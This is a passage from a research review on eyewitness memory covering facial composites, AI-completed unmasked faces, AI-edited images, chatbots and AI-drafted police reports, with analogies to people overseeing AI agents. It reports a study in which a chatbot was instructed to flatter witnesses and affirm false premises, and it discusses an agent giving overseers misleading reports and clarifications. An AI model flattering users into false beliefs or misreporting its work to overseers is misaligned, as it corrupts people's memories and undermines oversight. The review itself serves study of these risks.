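*AI assistance improves people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect eyewitness lineup identifications* (Kelso, Dobolyi and colleagues, 2025, in PNAS) addressed that gap and reported the improvement its title describes. Kelso's master's thesis, *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?* (2024), gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. Without AI help, people could tell correct identifications from incorrect ones to some extent. AI help improved this ability when the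 witness had mentioned a feature or claimed to recognize the face, but made no clear difference when the witness had said only that the face was familiar.

This improvement in discrimination is better evidence for relying on AI than a rise in agreement would be, because trusting every witness a little more or a little less would not produce it. But it does not show that the people added anything to the AI. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, describe the AI in Kelso and colleagues' work as a better predictor than unaided people. If so, participants who copied its estimates would have improved too, just as the reviewer improved from 55% to 75%. The AI also supplied an estimate rather than a reconstruction, so it could not pass on invented details.

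### When the AI is wrong in the cases that matter

People who worry about contamination can accept nearly all of this. They reply that the benefit lasts only while the AI is right in the cases that matter, and that its errors may be the ones people are worst at catching.

Argueta and colleagues tested such a case. Police use facial recognition software to search a database for the person in a surveillance image and may then put the closest match in a lineup. If the culprit is not in the database, the closest match is an innocent lookalike. The researchers built lineups around lookalikes from collections of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs. The larger the collection, the more likely participants were to pick the innocent person, and the more confident they were in the mistake. Police databases can hold tens of millions of images. In one real case, a robbery victim picked Porcha Woodruff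 from a lineup after a facial recognition search had led police to her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit had not mentioned a pregnancy. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Better software can make the human check harder. Argueta and colleagues cite work by Clothier and colleagues in which more accurate matching software made examiners worse at choosing among its candidates, because the wrong candidates looked more like the target.

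Suppose the reviewer's errors overlap with the AI's in this way. She is still right 55% of the time and the AI 75%, but she is now right on only a fifth of the questions that the AI gets wrong. When they disagree, the AI is right 83% of the time, so the case for deferring to it looks even stronger than before. But when they agree, the AI is right only 71% of the time, which is less than the 75% her employer could have assumed without asking her. Her agreement should therefore make her employer slightly less confident in the AI's answer, but it will probably have the opposite effect.

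In the University of Colorado Boulder's *How AI can enhance the accuracy of eyewitness identification* (2024), Dobolyi, one of Kelso's co-authors, puts a condition on using such tools: "if we can confirm their accuracy". Researchers can do that for eyewitness identification by staging a crime, because they then know who the culprit is. An overseer often has no known answer to check against, especially when the work is too difficult to judge without an AI's help.

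## Do facial composites impair later recognition?

Since the 1970s, researchers have staged crimes to test whether composites make witnesses worse at recognising the culprit. They can check this because they know who committed the staged crime. The results differ between witnesses who build a composite and witnesses who only see one. People easily confuse the two sets of results because the best-known paper, from 2005, reported harm to both groups.

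### Building a composite

Tredoux and colleagues pooled 56 results from 23 studies of builders, with 2,276 participants, and expressed each result as an odds ratio. This is the builders' odds of making a particular choice divided by the controls' odds. If 75% of witnesses pick the culprit, for example, the odds are 3 to 1, and if 50% do, the odds are 1 to 1. A ratio of 1 means that building made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that builders made that choice less often than controls.

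| Choice | Odds ratio, all studies (95% confidence interval) | Without the two 2005 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the culprit | 0.67 (0.41–1.11) | 1.01 (0.73–1.40) |
| Picked a filler with the culprit present | 0.96 (0.62–1.49) | 0.71 (0.51–1.00) |
| Picked anyone with the culprit absent | 0.93 (0.68–1.28) | no outliers to remove |

If two thirds of controls pick the culprit, an odds ratio of 0.67 means that about 57% of composite builders would do so (interval 45% to 69%). Without the 2005 experiments, the figure for builders would be 67% (59% to 74%). The other studies therefore make a large loss unlikely, but they are consistent with a loss of about eight points. The small drop in filler picks only just reached statistical significance (p = .049) and could easily be due to chance.

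The analysis left out the two most damaging results, but the overall effect was not significant even with them included. Eight different statistical checks marked them as outliers. In the first 2005 experiment, the odds of picking the culprit were 47 times as high for controls as for people who had built a composite. Publication bias doesn't seem to have hidden the harm either. Ten of the 23 results on culprit picks came from unpublished work, and the overall spread of results suggests that any missing studies are ones in which building a composite helped.

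The most direct check is an unpublished 2007 replication by Maskow and colleagues, which used the same three minutes of viewing as the first 2005 experiment. In it, 98% of builders and 100% of controls picked the culprit. Because nearly everyone succeeded, a small loss would not have shown up, but a fall from 84% to 10% would have been obvious. Maskow and colleagues then cut the viewing time to 16 seconds. In two further comparisons, builders scored 77% and controls 80% in one, and builders scored 83% and controls 93% in the other.

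Tredoux and colleagues cannot explain why the 2005 results were so different, and they think a reviewer who called the effects implausible may have been right. They point out that the first experiment showed people the identical photograph at study and in the lineup, which tests memory for a picture as much as memory for a face. Its viewing time of 180 seconds was also far above the median of 16. Either feature could have raised the controls' score, but the builders saw the same photograph for just as long. Neither feature applies to the second 2005 experiment, in which people saw the face on film for about 21 seconds and builders still did far worse.

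Some experiments even found a benefit. In a 2014 study by Davis and colleagues, 67% of participants who built a composite picked the culprit from a lineup, compared with 45% of controls. Participants built their composites soon after seeing the face and saw the lineup soon after that, so building may have worked as a rehearsal whose benefit would have faded within days.

Most of the pooled studies used older systems, in which the witness assembles a face from separate eyes, noses and mouths. Newer "holistic" systems work with whole faces. In one, EFIT-V, the witness sees nine faces and picks the closest match, the program generates nine more that resemble it, and the process repeats until the witness is satisfied. Holistic systems might disturb the memory less, because people remember faces as wholes, or they might do more harm, because they produce a more lifelike face that could compete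 with the memory.

Pike, Brace and colleagues (2019), in *Advances in Facial Composite Technology*, tested both kinds of system with delays closer to those of a real investigation. They showed 245 people a film of someone stealing a phone from an office. About two days later, everyone described the thief. Some then built a composite with EFIT-V, some used an older feature-based system called E-FIT, and the rest built none. About 20 days after that, they all viewed a lineup of nine photographs.

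| Group | Picked the culprit when present | Picked someone when the culprit was absent |
|---|---|---|
| No composite | 61% | 43% |
| E-FIT | 65% | 39% |
| EFIT-V | 73% | 35% |

Both groups of builders did slightly better than controls on both lineups, but none of the differences was significant. Pike and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude an effect above a chosen size, and concluded that any effect was negligible. That conclusion is a little strong given only about 40 people in each cell. By a rough calculation, the E-FIT data are consistent with anything from a 17-point loss in correct picks to a 25-point gain.

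In the doctoral thesis *The Use of Facial Composites in Person Identification*, Garcia-Solley tested another holistic system, EvoFIT, on 80 students. After two days, 90% of those who had built a composite and 100% of controls picked the right face from a lineup. After ten weeks, the figures were 60% and 65%. Each group had 20 people, so these gaps amount to two people and one person. Waiting ten weeks clearly reduced accuracy more than building a composite did. Every lineup contained the target, so the thesis provides no evidence on false accusations.

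### When the lineup contains the composite's mistakes

In real cases, police may put a man in a lineup because he looks like the composite. Most of the pooled studies did not reproduce this situation. Few reported how closely anyone in the lineup resembled the composite, and most did not record which face in a target-absent lineup represented the innocent suspect.

A few experiments did build lineups around the composite, and builders did worse in them. In a 1987 study by Comish, which Garcia-Solley describes, only 14% of builders picked the right face, compared with 44% of controls. Builders were drawn to a face that repeated the errors in their own composite. Topp-Manriquez, McQuiston and Malpass (2016), in *Facial composites and the misinformation effect*, had 240 people look at a face for a minute and asked half of them to build a composite of it. A week later everyone chose from six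 images: the original face, the composite and four blends of the two. According to Garcia-Solley, 16% of builders chose correctly, compared with 31% of the others. Builders were more likely to choose a blend.

Neither study is among the 23 that Tredoux and colleagues pooled, and neither is much like a police lineup. In both, the original "face" was a composite, so it looked unusually similar to what the builders produced. Topp-Manriquez and colleagues also gave people no option to reject all six images. Still, these studies tested the situation in which a builder's errors would matter most, and both found harm. Building a composite may leave ordinary recognition intact but make witnesses more likely to identify an innocent man whose face matches the composite's errors.

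Tredoux and colleagues suggest why building a composite might usually not impair the builder's later recognition. Misinformation tends to fail when people notice that it clashes with what they remember, and most composites in these studies did not look like real faces. Builders would therefore have little trouble telling their memory of the composite from their memory of the person. Ratings collected by Pike and colleagues cast some doubt on this, because builders evidently miss many of the faults in their own composites. They gave them an average of 7.0 out of 10 for likeness, while people who knew the culprits gave them 4.6.

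### Seeing someone else's composite

A witness who sees another witness's composite in the news did not see it being made, and so cannot tell which parts were guesses. Sporer and colleagues found ten experiments on such viewers. The experimenters had reported their results too inconsistently for a proper meta-analysis, so Sporer and colleagues took simple averages, which give small and large experiments equal weight. They also had to read some values off printed graphs.

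The clearest demonstration is one of the oldest, a 1985 study by Jenkins and Davies. They showed 97 people a videotape of an intruder in a classroom and, in a second experiment, showed 210 people a tape of a shoplifter. Experienced operators had prepared an accurate composite of each culprit and versions with a deliberate mistake, such as curly hair instead of straight or an added moustache. Each participant saw an accurate composite, a misleading one or none, and then filled in a checklist of the culprit's features. People who had seen a misleading composite tended to report the false feature, and nobody else made that error.

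In the shoplifting experiment, participants also looked at a twelve-person lineup that included the shoplifter and three people with the misleading feature. Of the participants who had seen an accurate composite or no composite, 39.7% picked the shoplifter and nobody picked one of those three. Of those who had seen a misleading composite, 12.0% picked the shoplifter and 41.0% picked one of the three with the misleading feature. The results were much the same whether participants saw the composite and lineup 20 minutes, two days or a week after the tape.

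The result could reflect deference to the composite rather than a change in memory. A witness with a vague memory of a shoplifter might assume that the composite came from someone with a better view, and choose the man with the moustache for that reason. This could be sensible if composites were usually accurate. In either case, the composite would have influenced the second witness's choice.

Five other experiments measured both correct picks and mix-ups in lineups that included the culprit. Davies and Jenkins ran two, Gibling (Jenkins under a new surname) and Davies ran one in 1988, and Franzen and Sporer ran two in 1994. In the table, "others" are people who saw an accurate composite or none.

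| Experiment | Correct picks: others | Correct picks: misled | Mix-ups: others | Mix-ups: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins and Davies | 39.7% | 12.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Davies and Jenkins, longer film | 57.5% | 39.5% | not reported | 25.5% |
| Davies and Jenkins, early recall | 32.5% | 22.0% | 6.5% | 30.0% |
| Gibling and Davies | 48.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 22.9% |
| Franzen and Sporer, similar fillers | 38.9% | 56.0% | 1.9% | 12.0% |
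| Franzen and Sporer, varied fillers | 49.2% | 50.0% | 5.1% | 13.3% |

On average, mix-ups rose from 2.7% to 24.1%. They rose in every experiment that allows the comparison, while correct picks fell in only some of them. A misleading composite can evidently draw some witnesses to a lookalike without making the group as a whole worse at finding the culprit.

Franzen and Sporer also used lineups without the culprit, where mistaking the innocent suspect for the culprit could send that person to prison. With similar fillers, a misleading composite raised these mix-ups from 2% to 16%, even though the share of people who picked anyone fell slightly, from about 52% to 48%. The composite had shifted guesses from fillers, where an error is harmless, to the innocent suspect. Counting all false picks together, as Tredoux and colleagues had to do for builders, would have hidden this harm. With more varied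 fillers, mix-ups rose from 11.9% to 40%, and total false picks rose too.

Two experiments tested poor composites without planting a lookalike in the lineup. The 2005 paper's viewers made 40 points fewer correct picks than its controls. Unlike the result for builders, this one has a successful follow-up. In an unpublished thesis from 2009, Kempen showed people a face for five seconds and then used a different view of it in the lineup, which avoids the problem of identical photographs. Viewers picked the target 37% of the time and controls 65%. As in 2005, viewers picked no more fillers than controls did but rejected the whole lineup far more often, so they may only have become more cautious. (Kempen's builders did poorly too, at 44%, although the difference was not significant in the pooled analysis.)

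Dekle's 2006 experiment is the main evidence against impairment. Participants watched slides of a staged theft and wrote a description of the thief. The next day, some of them saw a composite that resembled one of the lineup fillers more than the thief. A day later, all participants saw a lineup or a single photograph. When the thief was in the lineup, 39% of those who had seen this composite picked him, compared with 45% of the others, a difference that was not significant. When he was absent, about half of each group correctly picked no one. Only 62 people gave a definite answer to the lineup with the thief in it, and they were divided among three composite conditions, so Dekle could easily have missed a drop of 15 or 20 percentage points, although Sporer and colleagues describe the experiment as having high statistical power. The error in Dekle's composite was also more ordinary than an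 added moustache, and may be closer to what witnesses see in practice.

### When a composite does harm

Sporer and colleagues conclude that a misleading composite impairs identification when the witness saw the culprit briefly, saw the composite shortly before the lineup, and faced fillers who did not look much like the culprit.

The evidence that composites impair later recognition is fairly good when the witness saw the culprit only briefly and when the lineup fillers don't resemble the culprit. Davies and Jenkins showed their shoplifter for 140 seconds, and mix-ups were about 26%, compared with 41% in the earlier 50-second experiment. Franzen and Sporer nearly halved mix-ups by using fillers who closely resembled the culprit. In such a lineup, a guessing witness has several plausible faces to choose from, and the composite's errors make the innocent suspect stand out less.

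The condition about timing is harder to accept. It fits the idea that the more recent image feels more familiar, but the 2005 viewers saw the composite two days before the lineup and still showed one of the largest losses on record. Either that result was unusual in some other way, or a composite seen well before a lineup can still impair recognition.

Accurate composites did no harm, which is why the researchers could combine the people who saw one with those who saw none. But the police do not know what the culprit looks like, so they cannot tell whether a composite is accurate or misleading when they publish it.

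All the exposure experiments used older composite systems, so none tests Jennifer Lynch's prediction that more realistic images, like those Goodyear's police made with ChatGPT, will do more harm. Pike and colleagues found no such harm from more lifelike composites, but their participants had built the images themselves. Few if any new experiments on building or viewing composites have appeared since 2020. Recent research has concentrated on getting better likenesses. For example, *The impact of forensic delay*, by Portch, Brown and colleagues, tests whether recalling a face early helps a witness build a composite of it later.

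### Recalling the face first

Witnesses can partly protect themselves by recording what they remember before they see anyone else's version. Davies and Jenkins had some participants fill in the checklist of facial features before seeing a misleading composite and others after. Those who filled it in first got more features right and fewer wrong, and the composite had much less effect on their choices in the lineup. In a 2015 study, Sporer and three colleagues found a related benefit when witnesses reread their own descriptions two or five weeks later.

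Gibling and Davies showed witnesses slides of the scene and gave them a "Guided Memory Interview", which takes them back through the event. This reduced errors overall and made the remaining errors less likely to match the composite, but it did not remove the effect. Sporer and colleagues say the interview came before the composite, but the title of the original paper, *Reinstatement of context following exposure to post-event information*, suggests it came afterwards. If so, the finding is more encouraging, because it would mean that the composite had not erased the original memory and better cues could still retrieve it.

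Davies and Jenkins warned that early recall may not protect a witness whose description omits an important feature or gets one wrong. A general description may not be enough, either. Dekle's participants described the thief before they saw a composite and showed no significant harm, but the 2005 viewers had also described the face first and did badly. A checklist may work better because it makes a witness commit to specific details, so someone who has already ticked "no moustache" has a reason to distrust a composite that has one.

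### How the law used this research

When Wisconsin's attorney general issued the 2009 draft policy on composites, the 2005 paper was the only statistically significant evidence that building one harms recognition. A 2001 meta-analysis had found the opposite, that people who built composites were 1.56 times as likely as controls to identify the culprit, but it covered only eight studies. Maskow and colleagues had already failed to replicate the 2005 result but had not published their work. The policy therefore based a general statement about memory on one striking and contested finding. The court in *State v. Henderson* read the evidence better when it declined to make a finding.

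Both documents were also about making composites, for which the evidence of harm is weak. The evidence is stronger for witnesses who see composites. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reported in 2018 that mistaken eyewitnesses featured in 69% of 367 exonerations and that a composite sketch featured in 27% of those misidentification cases. These wrongful convictions cannot settle whether composites impair recognition, because some may resemble Kirk Bloodsworth's, in which the composite led police to a lookalike.

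Sporer and colleagues suggest precautions for witnesses who have seen a composite, though they admit these are untested. Police should ask each witness when and how often they saw the composite, and which parts seemed right or wrong. Police could also show the lineup to people who never saw the crime, some of whom have seen the composite. If those people pick the suspect more often than chance, a real witness could do the same without remembering the culprit.

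There is therefore reason to worry that misleading composites contaminate viewers' memories, at least when those memories are weak and the lineup includes someone who shares the composite's errors. But building a composite has no established effect on witnesses' ability to recognise the culprit, so a general warning against asking them to build one is not justified.

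## Do AI-made images and reports change what people remember?

An image generator can make a face that passes for a photograph, which older composite systems could not, and it can work from half a photograph, without a witness. A false image can mislead people without changing their memories, so it helps to know how accurate these images are before asking how they affect the people who see them.

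### How accurate is an AI-completed face?

When someone asks an image generator to remove the mask from a person in a photograph, the program uses generative inpainting. It fills the covered area with what is statistically likely given the rest of the picture and the faces in its training data. The visible eyes and forehead give some indication of the lower face, but the program has no record of that person's own mouth and jaw. The finished image is equally sharp all over, so a viewer cannot see which part is a guess.

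Cooper and Farid (2026) measured how good the guesses are. They took photographs of 400 people, removed the lower half of each face and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to restore it. (Grok did the same for 80 of the faces.) They then compared each result with the original using ArcFace, a facial recognition program that turns a face into a list of 512 numbers. If two faces have lists a and b, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

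similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 is a perfect match. Two real photographs of one person averaged 0.71, and photographs of different people of the same race and gender averaged 0.04. The completed faces averaged 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini, so they resembled the right person far more than a stranger would, but far less than a second photograph. Some of that likeness presumably comes from the upper half of the face, which the programs did not have to generate.

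The completed faces also had the same pose and lighting as the originals, which may have raised their scores. But a real mask follows the shape of the jaw, which gives a program more information than a blank space does. Cooper and Farid therefore ran a second test with news photographs of 91 masked US senators, comparing each unmasked result with the senator's official portrait. ChatGPT averaged 0.41 and Gemini 0.37. The same request also gave a different face each time. When ChatGPT unmasked one senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, and someone who asks only once can't tell where in that range their result falls.

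To identify a person from such scores, an investigator has to choose a threshold above which two faces count as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses the right person more often.

| Chance that two strangers match | Real photographs of one person that fail to match | Unmasked senators who fail to match themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0000% | 17.3% |
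| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 28.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0006% | 40.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0049% | 52.3% |

Whether these rates are good enough depends on how many people could be behind the mask. Suppose it is one of ten officers known to have been at the scene. At the loosest threshold, the unmasked image has a 92% chance of matching the right officer and about a 9% chance of matching at least one of the other nine, so a match would be useful evidence. If it could be anyone in a database of a million people, a search at the loosest threshold would return about 10,000 strangers. A search at the strictest threshold would return about one stranger on average and find the right person less than half the time, so if it produced a single match, that match would be wrong slightly more often than right.

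Both calculations assume that completed faces match strangers no more often than real photographs do, because Cooper and Farid set their thresholds using real photographs. If the programs tend to produce average-looking jaws, the true figures could be worse. Their conclusion that nobody should use these tools to identify people seems right for open-ended searches, the kind that amateur investigators run online.

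Cooper and Farid describe two such cases, citing AFP and NPR among their sources. After the American activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in 2025, a supposed surveillance photograph of the gunman circulated widely. It was an AI-enhanced version of a grainy image, with almost entirely made-up facial features. Later, in Minnesota, a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed a civilian, and social media users asked Grok to remove the mask. The resulting picture led people to name the agent as Steve Grove, publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who published a denial.

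In these cases, the public treated inaccurate images as evidence, but the cases don't show that any witness's memory changed. Most people who shared the Minnesota picture had presumably never seen the agent, so they had no memory of him to distort. The people at risk would be bystanders who saw only his eyes above a mask and later came across a complete face online.

### Memory for pictures that an AI has altered

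In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs over two minutes, including holiday views, politicians and a wedding. Everyone then played Pac-Man for two minutes and looked at a second set of images. A quarter of the participants saw the same photographs again. Another group saw versions in which an AI tool had changed 12 of the 24, for example by adding a military vehicle or altering a woman's expression. The other two groups saw five-second AI-generated videos, one group's made from the original photographs and the other's from the edited ones. The researchers then asked everyone what had been in the *original* photographs. The results below are for the 12 photographs that had edited versions.

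| Second set of images | False memories (out of 12) | Correct memories (out of 12) | Confidence in false memories (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.27 | 7.94 | 4.54 |
| Videos of the originals | 2.84 | 6.98 | 4.38 |
| Edited photographs | 3.77 | 6.47 | 5.03 |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 4.64 | 5.26 | 5.41 |

People who saw edited photographs had 1.67 times as many false memories as the control group, and those who saw videos of the edited photographs had 2.05 times as many. The groups did about equally well on the 12 photographs that nobody had edited, so the edits probably caused the difference. People who saw the videos had significantly fewer correct memories than those who saw only the edited photographs, which is some evidence that more lifelike images do more damage. However, the researchers did not list the further increase in false memories among their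 significant differences.

A "false memory" here means any wrong answer, and some wrong answers may have been sensible guesses. The researchers had described the second set of pictures as "filtered" versions of the first, and a filter does not normally change whether a bride is smiling, so someone who couldn't remember her expression might reasonably have relied on the newer picture. Still, participants could have answered "unsure", and those who saw edits did so about as often as those who didn't. Their higher confidence also suggests that many of them believed they were remembering. That confidence could be a failure of source monitoring, since they had seen the altered detail a few minutes earlier, but in the wrong picture.

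All the second sets carried the label "AI-enhanced image", but the edits still had their effect. No group saw the edits without the label, so it may have reduced that effect. But the label didn't identify what had changed, so even a careful viewer would have had little information to work with.

### Misleading questions, summaries and chatbots

An AI system can also introduce a false detail in conversation. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question asked about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", but the robbers had arrived on foot. One group answered on a written form,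 another to a chatbot that simply read out the questions, and the third to a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each reply. The control group skipped this stage.

The researchers had instructed the last chatbot to agree with people and reinforce what they said. When someone accepted the false premise about the car, it told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and called their attention to detail "commendable". Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The figures are the share of the five false details that people reported as true.

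| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is an average of 1.82 false details out of five, though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of users. The false memories lasted a week, as they emphasise, but the control group's errors nearly doubled in that time, so the gap between the chatbot and control groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. The first memory test may have caused some of the control group's new errors by suggesting the false details. By the second test, the chatbot's effect was smaller than the often-quoted "three times as many false memories", though still substantial.

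This experiment fairly tests what a flattering interviewer can do, but its results don't generalize well to all AI interviewers, because one that asked neutral questions would have had no false premise to reinforce.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared how AI summaries and chatbot conversations affect memory. All 180 participants read an article. Four groups then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and in each case the AI was either honest or slipped in false information. A fifth group did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. This matters for overseers who read an agent's report and then ask the same agent to clarify it. If the agent is wrong about what it did, follow-up questions may give it more chances to mislead them, even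 though asking feels like checking.

In both of these experiments the researchers arranged for the AI to supply falsehoods, but Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) did not do so in *Tell Me What I Missed*. They showed 28 people a 36-second security video of a robbery, waited 15 minutes, and had them each write a witness statement with GPT's help. Some used the ordinary chatbot, and others used one that followed a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses. Some users of the ordinary version asked it for details they might have missed. A model with no record of the event can only guess at those details, so witnesses may contaminate their own memories by asking, even when no one intends to mislead them.

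In the ordinary group, people who thought they understood the event more clearly were more inclined to trust GPT's output. In the group with the protocol, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the event was a better guide to what they actually recalled. Each group had only about 14 people, so these patterns may not hold up. Everyone also had AI help, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have remembered better without it.

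### False details in an AI-written police report

The experiment by Spearing and colleagues comes closest to the dispute over AI-drafted police reports. Its 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of the same incident that was either accurate or contained false information. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident. False information significantly impaired their memory and influenced their perceptions, especially among people who identified strongly with the police.

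The day's delay is important because it gave participants' memory of the first account time to fade. In much of the other AI research, people see false details within minutes, when the original should still be fresh. A supervisor or prosecutor might face a similar delay, hearing about a case one day and getting the full report the next. The participants resemble these readers more than they resemble the officer, because they had only read about the incident, while an officer who was in the room can compare the draft with remembered sights and sounds. It is unclear whether officers' richer memory would protect them better against the false details, particularly after a frightening call.

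Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards. In one, participants looked for errors as they read the report. In the other, they watched body-camera footage of the incident. The researchers call both safeguards "largely effective" in the journal article. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, a conference abstract by Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), describes the protection as "partial". Both descriptions can be true if the safeguards removed most of the effect but not all of it.

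Looking for errors probably works because it makes people compare each claim with what they already know. Early recall likely helped witnesses resist misleading composites for the same reason. But the participants had an accurate account to compare the claims with, because they had read one the day before. A release manager who knows only what the agent has told her about a piece of code could look just as hard and find only the errors that sound odd or contradict something else the agent said. Going back to the source material is a more promising safeguard for her.

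An older experiment shows more clearly how much footage can help. *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) used real body-camera footage of an officer who had gone to a hotel to remove a drunk young man and ended up beating him with a baton. The accompanying report said the man had hit the officer and was carrying a knife, but the footage showed neither. The 408 participants read the report, watched the footage or did both, then answered six questions where an answer could match the report but not the footage.

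| Evidence | Answers that fitted only the report (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| Report alone | about 3.5 |
| Report and footage | about 2 |
| Footage alone | about 0.3 |

Watching six minutes of video removed a little under half of the report's effect. Watching the video before the report did not help more than watching it afterwards. People who watched it first gave slightly more answers that fitted the report, though the difference was not significant. A second experiment with 947 people gave similar results.

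Some of these answers may not have been memory errors. The report placed the knife in the man's pocket, where a camera might easily miss it, and the officer had been standing next to him. A viewer who remembered the footage perfectly might still have trusted the officer and concluded that there probably was a knife. That would also help explain why, among people who read the report and then watched the footage, those who identified more with the police gave more answers that fitted the report. Trust less easily explains answers about a blow that should have been visible on screen.

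The report also had a small benefit, since people who read it before watching the footage did slightly better on basic factual questions than people who only watched. Jones and colleagues think this is because the report stated things the video left unclear, such as why the officer wanted to make an arrest. Spearing and colleagues compared accurate AI reports with false ones, so their study shows the harm from the errors but not whether people remember more with an AI report than with none.

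Footage can also displace true memories. *Truth can be obscured by bodycam footage* (University of Sydney, 2020) summarises experiments by Paterson, Adams and MacDougall in which reviewing body-camera video usually made people's statements more complete and accurate. But some people who had already drafted a statement deleted true details because the camera had not captured them, which the researchers call "camera conformity". This is the loss that Stanley of the ACLU feared, in which an officer's memory stops being separate evidence, and here an accurate recording caused it.

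*Law and (rec)order* describes an earlier trial in which 11 officers wrote statements, watched footage from their own eyewear cameras and then corrected many, but not all, of their errors. The sample is small, but the result tentatively suggests that officers could write a first draft from memory and correct it after watching the footage, as long as somebody keeps the first draft.

There is better evidence that writing first protects people from other people's mistakes. In *Writing Alone or Together*, police officers wrote their own reports, discussed the incident with colleagues and could then revise their reports. About 59% made changes, but none added an error they had heard in the discussion. Officers who had not written their own report first did pick up such errors. Watching the footage first did not protect participants in *Believing is Seeing*, perhaps because they had not committed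 themselves to an account of it.

### Does it matter that an AI wrote the account?

People also misremember events after reading false information from other people, so an AI's false report might be another case of the misinformation effect. The most direct test is a pair of experiments in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT wrote misleading articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some participants saw the byline "ChatGPT" and others saw "Alex Kennedy" on the same text. The article influenced people's opinions under either name, with no significant difference between the two.

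The two experiments had 1,223 participants in total and six conditions each, so they would probably have detected a large difference but might have missed a small one. In both, the article did slightly better under ChatGPT's name, and a rough pooling of the two results gives a p-value of about .06, just above the usual .05 cut-off. The experiments also measured agreement with statements about economics rather than memory for an event.

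The same experiments tested whether trust in AI was responsible for the article's influence. A passage about AI's tendency to invent facts made people trust AI-generated information less but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on them. ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect either. Telling people afterwards that the article's claims were misleading, and summarising the criticisms of the theory, reduced the article's influence. When participants got both the general warning and the specific correction, Spearing and colleagues could no longer detect any influence. People seem to need to know what is wrong with an account, not just that it came from an unreliable kind of source.

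The robbery experiment suggests the same thing. People questioned by a scripted "AI police chatbot" did not accept a significantly larger share of the false details than people who answered the same questions on a form. Errors rose when the chatbot began to agree and elaborate. But a human interviewer who praised every wrong answer might have caused just as many errors, and the experiment didn't include one. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a social robot that gave people false information influenced their memories about as much as a human did.

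A byline test cannot detect differences in the writing itself, because both groups read the same AI-written text. Such differences may exist. In the same 2025 paper, Spearing and colleagues describe a study of tweets in which people were worse at spotting false information when an AI had written it, perhaps because the text was easier to read. On the present evidence, the label "AI" adds little or nothing to the effect of ordinary misinformation. Fluent text may strengthen that effect, as may a chatbot's ability to respond to each person individually, which a printed report doesn't have.

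### Planted errors and real ones

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose and inserted the false details. This is the right way to measure the effect of a false detail, but it doesn't measure how often AI systems supply one. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, editing a photograph raised the rate of false memories by about 12 points, from 19% to 31%. If a photo app altered one remembered detail in twenty, the average error rate across all details would rise by only about 0.6 points. That would hardly matter for a holiday album, but it could matter a great deal if the altered detail was whether a suspect had a weapon.

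Publicized errors are also a poor guide, because the most noticeable ones are the least likely to fool anyone. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes a report that an AI program drafted for police in Heber City. The officer's body camera had picked up dialogue from Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background, and the draft stated that the officer had turned into a frog. Nobody would remember the event that way, but the same fault would be far harder to catch if the film had been a crime drama and the stray line had been a threat.

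Law enforcement already uses AI for reports in which such a line could decide a case. In an opinion on the immigration crackdown in the Chicago area, US District Judge Sara Ellis noted that agents had used it to write use-of-force reports, according to Techdirt's *ChatGPT Is Pitching In To Help Federal Officers Misrepresent Confrontations With Protesters*, which quotes the Associated Press.

People make errors in such reports too. Jones and colleagues invented the knife in their hotel report, but the claim that the man had hit the officer apparently came from the officer's actual report. The officer's department later fired him, and he faced an assault charge. To learn whether AI drafting makes readers' memories worse overall, researchers would have to count the false details in AI-drafted and officer-written reports of the same incidents, then test which ones readers remember.

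## Do AI summaries and explanations sway people who can still check the evidence?

A release manager who has the code open can check any line she doubts, so if an AI's report misleads her, distorted memory can't be the reason.

Other features of the report might also sway the overseer. It may matter whether she reads it before or after the evidence. People can also mistake smooth writing for sound reasoning, and a confident tone could discourage her from checking. These causes call for different remedies. Showing her the report later, for example, would do little about a report that sounds too sure. Some influence needs no remedy, since deferring to a source that is usually right can be reasonable.

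### Summaries before or after the evidence

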